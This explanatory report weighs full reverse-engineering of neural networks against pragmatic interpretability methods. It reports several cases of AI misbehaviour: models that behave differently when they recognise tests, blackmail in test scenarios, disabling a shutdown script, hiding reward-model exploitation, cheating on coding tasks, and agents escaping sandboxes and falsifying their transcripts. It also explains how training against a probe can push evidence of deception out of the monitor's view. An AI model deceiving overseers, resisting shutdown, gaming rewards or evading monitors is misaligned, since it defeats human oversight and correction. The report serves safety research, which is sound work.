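# Dividing interpretability research between full reverse-engineering and applied methods when AI timelines are short

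## The two agendas and the decision to be made

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models, often by studying their internal computations. It is needed because developers of a neural network design only the training process, whereas programmers choose every step of ordinary software. The network acquires its capabilities during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities, and in almost all cases do not.

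Interpretability researchers disagree about how fully they should try to explain a network. The ambitious agenda, also called full reverse-engineering, aims at a complete or nearly complete account of how a network computes. Researchers who follow the pragmatic agenda pick safety problems on current models, use the simplest method that works, and measure success on concrete tasks. Anyone with limited researchers and money has to decide how much to give each agenda without knowing how much time remains for the results to be useful.

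### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers that multiply and add them, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. The multipliers are called weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for each input, so they change with every new sentence. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Anyone who has the model's files can read every weight and activation, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

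A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French. A single neuron often responds to several different features, and so do larger components. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap. *The Story So Far*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a combination of neurons that represented "God" in a very simple network of 512 neurons.

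Two neurons are enough to show how superposition can work. Their activations mark a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share it if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Suppose concept A is present at strength 1 and the other two are absent. Measuring along A's direction gives 1, while measuring along B's or C's gives −0.5, and a function that replaces negative values with zero removes these false readings. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. It also means a researcher who looks at only one neuron sees a mixture of concepts.

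A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add and carry, but the network had found a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood it only in retrospect.

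Finding such a circuit takes the same steps as reverse-engineering an engine. The researcher breaks the object into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and tests the hypotheses. If a test fails, either the breakdown or the hypotheses need more work. Much interpretability research works in the opposite order, starting from a concept that a human has chosen, such as deception, and looking for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

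A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activity into parts by approximating it as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features. The approximation error is the difference between x and the sum. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property they have chosen, such as deception.

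Researchers can change a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the model's internal activations. They can obtain one by running two contrasting prompts and taking the difference between the activations. Some techniques don't require looking at the internals. For example, many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it. To check whether any of these methods works, researchers often use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. They can then compare a method's findings with the flaw they trained in.

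### What each agenda aims at

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, set out the ambitious agenda in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Its goal is "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding and proposes using tests to measure progress towards it.

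To test an explanation of when a feature becomes active, researchers simulate the feature's activations from the explanation alone, substitute them for the real ones and check whether the model performs as well as before. To test an account of a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the account is right. If performance drops, the account is missing something. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and try to pass stricter ones over time. An early milestone would be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, because researchers could learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

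Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the fullest statement of the pragmatic agenda in the same week. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues start from the aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, go well. In their approach, a project needs a "North Star", which is an intermediate goal that would bring this closer, and a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal for future models.

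Nanda and colleagues give the example of models that behave better when they recognise a test. The broad aim is to be able to evaluate how well future models are aligned, meaning how well they pursue the goals people intend. The North Star is to stop models acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to see whether an intervention suppresses this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by asking whether success would persuade them that they had moved towards the North Star. A lie detector that catches only open admissions of lying could get a perfect score on a badly chosen task but miss strategic deception.

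The team tries simple methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought, and builds something more complex only after those have failed. Researchers may explore without a proxy task for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but must then find an objective way to check what they found. The team also distinguishes its pragmatic approach from applied interpretability in the narrow sense, though the two often use the same tools. In an applied project, such as a monitor for present-day misuse, the present-day task is the goal, whereas in a pragmatic project it is a source of evidence about how to handle later systems.

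Nanda and colleagues classify research in a two-by-two table. One axis separates white-box methods, which look at a model's internal activity or weights, from black-box methods, which do not. The other separates work that tries to understand or explain behaviour from work with some other use. The version below adds an example to each cell.

| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
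| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability (tracing a circuit) | Model internals (steering a model, or monitoring it with a probe) |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability (reading the chain of thought) | Standard machine learning (training a model on its outward behaviour) |

The DeepMind team used to work only in the top left cell. It now counts three of the four cells as its field, all except standard machine learning. Black-box interpretability is broader than the example suggests. It includes the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

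The table is limited as a guide to dividing a budget because it sorts methods, and both agendas fall in the top left cell. Counting the people who do mechanistic interpretability would therefore not show how many of them are attempting full reverse-engineering.

### Where the boundary lies

SAEs show how hard it is to separate the two agendas. Many researchers adopted them as a step towards reading any activation in a network. Nanda and colleagues now think SAEs leave far too much approximation error to count as reverse-engineering, and that they describe what a network represents but not how it computes. But the team still uses SAEs to find things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

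The goal of full understanding is just as hard to define. A commenter on Gao's post considered three readings, one of which is that a particular person could answer any question about the AI system without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. Another reading is that the person only needs to be able to answer any one question, given plenty of time. But a perfect answer would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong, which again requires understanding the whole network.

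That leaves a weaker reading, in which the answers are fallible but much more robust than anything pragmatic methods can offer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but two findings have complicated it. One is self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has disabled. The other is "negative heads", components that push against the answer the rest of the network promotes. The commenter also asks why a goal reduced this far should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

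The objection applies to the phrase "full understanding" more than to the research done under that name. The same commenter likes most of the ambitious projects, wants them in the overall portfolio and suspects that the disagreement with Gao over what to do is small. The wider field also has no definition that would settle the matter. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Both sides can work within this definition, since the ambitious side can stress the arbitrary inputs and the pragmatic side the practical goals.

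A budget still has to separate the two agendas, and the most usable criterion is what result would count as success for a project. Gao would count a simpler and more faithful account of a circuit as progress even if no safety task became easier. Nanda and colleagues want to judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. By this criterion, a project to reduce the approximation error of SAEs is ambitious, and a project that uses the same SAEs to uncover a model organism's hidden goal is pragmatic. Some projects will meet both standards and can go under either heading, provided nobody counts them twice.

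### Who decides, and what they divide

A team leader decides by assigning existing staff. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one such reassignment at the AI company Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A funder decides by choosing which organisations to support, and has to guess what other funders will do. For a single researcher, the choice may be which job to take.

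The executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced that last kind of choice in 2026. ARC looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, an agenda the director considers quite similar to ambitious interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, the director gives the agenda roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's labour obsolete, and explains why it was still chosen over many other options. The director still spends some time advising governments and AI developers.

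These people divide researchers' time, computing power and access to frontier models, the most capable ones at any given moment. Time and computing power are much easier to buy than frontier access. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that working inside Google DeepMind gives them frontier models, the data used to train them and a great deal of computing power, but they expect their approach to suit outsiders too, since simple techniques tend to need less computation. Some ambitious work doesn't need frontier access because researchers train their own small models, as Gao's team does. A university group and a company team with equal budgets may therefore have good reason to split them differently.

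The choice is nearly always about where to add the next researcher or dollar. The benefit of adding one more can be low even for an agenda that is very valuable as a whole. Nanda and colleagues, who are among the sharpest advocates of a shift, call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say that it should not stop. They argue that the next interpretability researcher is more likely to make a difference with pragmatic work. That depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work, and they admit that they find it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The choice becomes all or nothing only when a team is too small to divide or a researcher can do only one project properly.

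A deadline changes the choice because the two agendas tend to produce their value at different times. A research result that arrives after the deadline is too late to affect the outcome at stake, so the value of a result has to be multiplied by the probability that it arrives in time. The ARC director's 10% is a figure of this kind, since it covers both whether the research can succeed and whether it can succeed soon enough. Pragmatic projects aim at results that people can use within months, and a programme that ends early keeps whatever it has finished. Much of the hoped-for value of a complete account comes near the end, so an early deadline may cut it off. Another commenter on Gao's post suggested that a "promising" ambitious agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. A funder who expects to have three years would judge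 such an agenda very differently. The disagreement also goes beyond the deadline. Nanda and colleagues particularly value work that is useful within two to five years, but they would still want frequent checks against concrete tasks if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research with such checks makes faster progress.

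## What applied methods have delivered and where they may stop working

Most of the pragmatic work worth considering dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from auditing, in which investigators look for hidden flaws in a model, usually before its release. To estimate the return on such work, a funder needs to know how often it found something that cheaper methods would have missed, and how long its methods are likely to keep working.

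### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it said the situation looked like a test, so the model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used steering to tell these apart. They collected fourteen directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They then reran the scenarios while steering against one direction at a time.

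Steering against each direction made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, it also made the model misbehave, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and in 8–9% at most. Steering along ten random SAE features reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effect.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that simple methods can outperform more complex ones. By their account, the most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite the effort researchers had put into them. The comparison was not quite even, because Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common strength but let the strengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary. In a further experiment, where an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, one SAE feature and one prompt-pair vector each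 increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Still, writing two prompts takes very little work, so it would be preferable to training an SAE even if both methods worked equally well.

A more serious doubt is whether steering uncovered the misbehaviour or caused it. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might represent both recognition of tests and good conduct, so subtracting it would remove both. The company considers this less likely because the prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves. Nanda and colleagues also report that many vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without leading to blackmail, so the Anthropic team had to keep experimenting.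 Searching until misbehaviour appears makes it more likely that the chosen vector causes it.

Steering had weaker effects in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, and in a test about financial crime misbehaviour stayed at zero. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 probably scored well partly because it recognised the tests and partly because the model had improved. The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

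### Explaining shutdown resistance and redirecting training

Google DeepMind's team used simpler methods to investigate a more alarming behaviour. A model worked through maths problems in a command-line environment and was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The environment also contained the shutdown script, which models sometimes disabled even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

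White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. They concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. They then changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model always complied after this change.

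The model's response to the changed prompt is better evidence than its chain of thought, which can misrepresent its reasons. If the model had been trying to preserve itself, it should sometimes have resisted the clearer instruction too. The finding covers one model in one setting, and other models may resist for other reasons. For budgeting purposes, the study counts as a success for interpretability researchers but not for white-box tools, since the team stopped before using any.

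The same team supervised a project that changed a model instead of diagnosing one. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data. Several ideas failed, including removing the unwanted concept from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. They succeeded with concept ablation, which removes the model's activity along the directions that correspond to the concept during fine-tuning (further training). The model can't use the concept, so training pushes it towards another solution. The method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated ways.

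In a companion post, Google DeepMind names two obstacles to using such methods in production. Developers would have to significantly change their training systems, and they would first have to check that the method beats collecting better data, which is a very strong baseline.

### Reading activations as words

Steering and concept ablation require researchers to know which concept matters. Two methods published in 2026 can suggest what a model is representing before anyone has a hypothesis.

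Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

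FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The main objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries to start them off in sensible English.

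NLA descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The case is persuasive because the faulty data exist even if the descriptions are unreliable.

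Many descriptions contain false details. For a text about Korean history, an NLA got the theme right but named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, especially when a claim recurs at neighbouring positions in the text. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Most of the training for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers consider it impractical to read every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

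The Jacobian lens is cheaper and cruder. It produces a list of single tokens that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer would alter the activations in the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts:

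J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at the layer under study, and h_final is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. If activity along some direction makes "fake" more likely across many texts, "fake" will rank high whenever the model is active along that direction, even if the model never outputs it.

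In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and invented other news without explaining why. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at that point in the text, which suggests the model had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. He writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses and less good at confirming them.

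Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to repeat the steering result in a different way. In their scenario, an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair, and the model can read the emails. Sonnet 4.5's responses called the scenario a test in 71% of 180 runs, and the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the responses mentioned a test in 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%).

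Nanda is wary of this result because the intervention may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and what a model has written affects what it does next. He still thinks there is probably a real effect, since the model had not blackmailed anyone even in the roughly 50 runs where it never mentioned a test. If each run independently had a 7% chance of blackmail, that many runs without any would occur only about 2% of the time.

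The lens misses concepts that need more than one token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Sonnet 4.5. Some positions in a text also give noisy sensitivities that corrupt the lens's average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

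### Comparisons with cheaper methods

Few studies show how much white-box methods add to what an investigator could learn without them. The most informative comparison comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues devised in 2025, in which investigators try to find a model organism's hidden goal.

The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators had to find its underlying aim of pleasing reward models, and an investigator who noticed the chocolate had found only one effect of that aim.

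Success here may not be strong evidence for interpretability. In earlier work, AI agents acting as investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them, so the SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text. A real model's training data is unlikely to include a paper describing its hidden goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with AI agents, and trained both their NLA and their SAE on generic text. Agents with the NLA could identify the hidden goal without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the collection containing the invented documents, they did well with search alone and the NLA added nothing. Many agents searched for "reward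 model" and found the fictional study almost at once. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game.

These results support the objection to the earlier successes but also partly answer it, because the NLA was most useful where search could not work. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer also did not mention reward models, so an investigator who picked the wrong layer could have missed the goal.

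Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the same kind of model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even when the user only asked for 17 times 23, and they never appeared there for a model without the hidden goal. However, the researchers already knew which two words to count. Nanda was impressed but cautioned that artificial training may cause a model to represent its narrow training topic constantly, which would make a model organism easier to read than a real misaligned model.

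They also gave an AI investigator the lens, an SAE or an NLA and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The lens did slightly better than the SAE overall and about as well as the NLA on four transcripts. On the other two, it did much worse than the NLA, scoring 4.5 out of ten against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. The NLA had an advantage because the correct answers came from earlier NLA findings. All three investigators had a white-box tool, so the test does not measure how much such a tool adds to reading the transcript carefully.

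Unspoken awareness of tests is similarly hard to verify. Using the NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations in which the model never mentioned a test. They accept that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in an evaluation might also work, but they prefer the NLA because the model might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model could lie. Neither method can be checked directly against what the model believed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) works around this problem by testing the Jacobian lens on a model built to have this unspoken awareness.

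The argument for monitoring a model's internals with probes is largely that they need little extra computation. A monitor has to run every time people use the model, and a probe reuses calculations the model is already doing. Google DeepMind cites work by Cunningham and colleagues showing that such monitors detect misuse of frontier models well, and suggests using probes as a first layer that passes suspicious cases to checks that need more computation. The Jacobian lens may also be efficient enough for this. An engineer's analysis, *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), found that monitoring with a small dictionary of words adds almost nothing to the computation needed to generate text. Probes for deception are less mature, partly because it is hard to establish which examples count as deception.

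The record suggests that pragmatic work produces useful results fairly quickly, but that each result has a more modest effect. Anthropic used steering and NLAs in audits of models it was about to release, and the improved version of the Jacobian lens came out within three months of the July 2026 original. Most of these projects produced information about a model, so their effect on safety depends on what the developer does with it. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, which makes the next project look more likely to succeed than it is.

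Outside researchers should expect different results from those of a company team. Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the success of Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to study new frontier models. But Nanda's group reproduced the lens on a 27-billion-parameter model using only 25 short texts, and built a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight chips. The core results held up, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker.

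### Training against the signal

The main argument that pragmatic methods have a ceiling starts from the way developers are likely to use them. Suppose a probe detects deception, and the developer adds its score to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how heavily the probe's score counts. Training can lower the score by making the model less deceptive or by moving the evidence of deception to where the probe doesn't measure it, and both count the same in the formula. A simple probe measures activity along one direction, so activations with 5,000 dimensions can change in 4,999 independent directions without affecting the score. Later layers would have to use the information from its new location, but training adjusts those layers too.

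Training against an interpretability signal makes the signal less reliable, and this happens faster when more information from the signal flows back into training. Adding the signal's score to the loss gives the training algorithm exact information about how to lower that score. Discarding a model that fails an audit and training another applies much weaker pressure, because each audit gives little more than a pass or fail. A monitor that only alerts a person applies almost no pressure until that person changes the training in response.

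Google DeepMind's team accepts the central point, writing that "sufficient gradient-descent pressure breaks" methods that use a model's internals to influence training. It also warns that developers could accidentally make chains of thought less informative if some part of training puts pressure on them. It responds by using these methods for gentle nudges. In concept ablation, for example, the model has another way to do well on the training examples, and at some point learning that way becomes easier than working around the intervention. The team also values white-box methods because their weaknesses differ from those of other safety techniques, so one method may catch a model that evades another.

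Experiments with the Jacobian lens give some indirect evidence about how signals respond to training. Gurnee and colleagues examined successive versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high in the lens's output on ordinary coding requests, and this signal grew when training rewarded cheating. Later safety training weakened the signal and made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The experiment shows that a signal can weaken while part of the problem remains, but it doesn't show that the model learned to hide, because the misbehaviour declined too.

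The signal had also appeared before the rewards for cheating began, when the model had trained only on documents describing the cheats. An auditor might take that as an early warning or a false alarm.

The lens might also miss misbehaviour in a model that was never trained against it. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing can bypass the representations the lens reads, and suggest well-practised misbehaviour might too. The blackmail scenario required deliberate planning, the kind of thinking the lens reads best.

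The ceiling argument is therefore strongest against plans to train models on a monitor's output or to rely on one monitor as the last defence, and much weaker against occasional audits. It also applies to partial results from the ambitious agenda, because a model can move information out of a partly understood circuit just as it can move information away from a probe.

### Methods and the next generation of models

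A method can also fail because models change. The shutdown study depended on a readable chain of thought, which future models may not provide. Google DeepMind expects the field to move eventually to latent reasoning, in which a model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. That would break chain-of-thought monitoring. Nanda thinks it could also weaken methods such as the Jacobian lens, since heavy training in latent reasoning may make a model's representations less like human language.

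So far, some methods have carried over from one model to the next. Anthropic used prompt-pair steering on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it reduced both stated and unstated signs of test awareness. They also trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But these models all reason in words, so there is little evidence about whether the methods would carry over to models that use latent reasoning.

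Nanda and colleagues reply that trying a method on the most capable current model is one of the best ways to predict whether it will work on the next. They usually advise waiting for better models when today's are poor stand-ins for future ones. That makes sense if there will be time between the arrival of those models and the point when the methods must work, but fast progress could leave little. This is less of a problem for methods that are quick to rebuild, such as steering vectors, which a team can redo for a new model far faster than an NLA.

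### Task scores and understanding

Another criticism would apply even if the methods kept working. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research has two separate aims, learning about a model and improving a chosen measure of safety. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to serve both, but Yogesh expects researchers to prioritize the measure over learning because improvement on it is easier to see. Projects that study a model's internals would then have to beat black-box methods despite needing resources that those methods don't, and the projects that continued would be the ones that scored well, whether or not they explained anything.

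Yogesh's example is the NLA. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, so the NLA does not explain how the model works. The description may also include thoughts that the model never had, which is dangerous in a safety monitor. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the measure.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both weaknesses. But an unreliable tool can still be useful. In the Russian-language case, the researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, then confirmed the explanation by finding the faulty data. The criticism is stronger where no such check exists, as when an NLA's description attributes to a model an unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

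Pragmatists reply more broadly that a task can measure understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. Nanda and colleagues ask only that the prediction be about something that can be described without interpretability's own concepts. They prefer evidence that a vector changes how often a model attempts blackmail to a claim that an SAE feature appears to represent awareness of tests.

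This answers the claim that tasks and understanding are opposed, but leaves open whether researchers should choose the task in advance. Lindsey told Nanda's team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In one project Lindsey supervised, researchers began by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then turned to practical uses such as making the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have failed had it started from a proxy task. They make an exception for Lindsey's team because it has early access to models and good judgement about which leads to follow, and they expect that few other groups could justify the same freedom.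 A funder who judged projects by task scores from the first month would therefore probably lose some like this one, including a few that would later have produced useful tools.

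## What full reverse-engineering promises and how far it has come

Full reverse-engineering takes far longer than an exploratory project of a month or two. Its supporters think a complete account of a network would let people do things that probes, steering and reading the chain of thought never will. So far researchers have fully explained only small pieces of small models. In late 2026, however, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that large models are much easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed.

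### What a complete account would make possible

Two models can behave identically for different reasons. One may be honest while the other is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only because doing so serves a hidden goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes such cases much easier to tell apart, and compares this to debugging a program. Finding a bug by printing a few values at a time takes many experiments and often gives a misleading picture. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, the programmer may notice several wrong assumptions at once.

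An incident in July 2026 showed how heavily investigators can depend on what a model writes. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries. Nobody seems to have examined the main model's activations, and afterwards even OpenAI's researchers could not query the model.

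The incident supports white-box methods in general, since a good probe might also have helped. Very rare failures are a stronger argument for full reverse-engineering. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, testers who try n random inputs see no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They need about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes about three billion tests.

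ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such a failure without observing one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it. Researchers would use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour, then combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive. Finally, they would train the model to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. That step would put the estimate under the same training pressure that breaks probes, so the plan needs an estimate that training cannot lower just by moving the problem to where the estimator misses it.

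Gao also expects understanding to carry over to future systems better than a technique that merely works, which matters because AGI will probably look very different from today's models. A software repair found by changing settings until the program worked can fail at any time, because nobody learned why it helped. A developer who knows why an alignment method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable agrees that many ambitious projects are more likely to generalise to very different systems. But this advantage applies to knowledge of how networks work in general, since a catalogue of one model's circuits could go out of date as quickly as a probe.

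Understanding might also let developers repair a fault at its source. *The Story So Far* describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them. Another commenter on Gao's post thinks the ambitious agenda could ultimately achieve much more than applied methods for this reason, because developers could see what had gone wrong instead of only training against a warning signal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many of the risks of generative AI arise because nobody can see how it works.

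There are few examples of such repairs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, believes that interpretability can help with safety in the long run, but had no success story of this kind to cite in August 2025.

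### From two dozen attention heads to a few channels

Gao measures progress by comparing two results three years apart. In 2022, researchers worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies an indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit responsible consists mostly of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others send a signal to ignore the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

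The circuit contains over two dozen heads, and each has 64 channels, the separate numbers it uses to carry information. That makes more than 1,500 channels for one simple behaviour. The account also leaves out the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers that contain the model's neurons.

Gao's team at OpenAI found much simpler circuits in 2025 by training weight-sparse models. The training forces nearly all the weights to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. The team could then explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

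One of these circuits closes quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Gao reports that fully understanding such a circuit often takes no more than a day's work.

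The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 team explained an existing model, whereas Gao's team built new models that were easier to explain. Gao concedes this but guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models. They might connect a sparse model to an ordinary one for a narrow range of inputs, or make only part of a network sparse. The circuits that Gao's team isolated are also much easier to interpret than neurons and connections picked at random from the same network.

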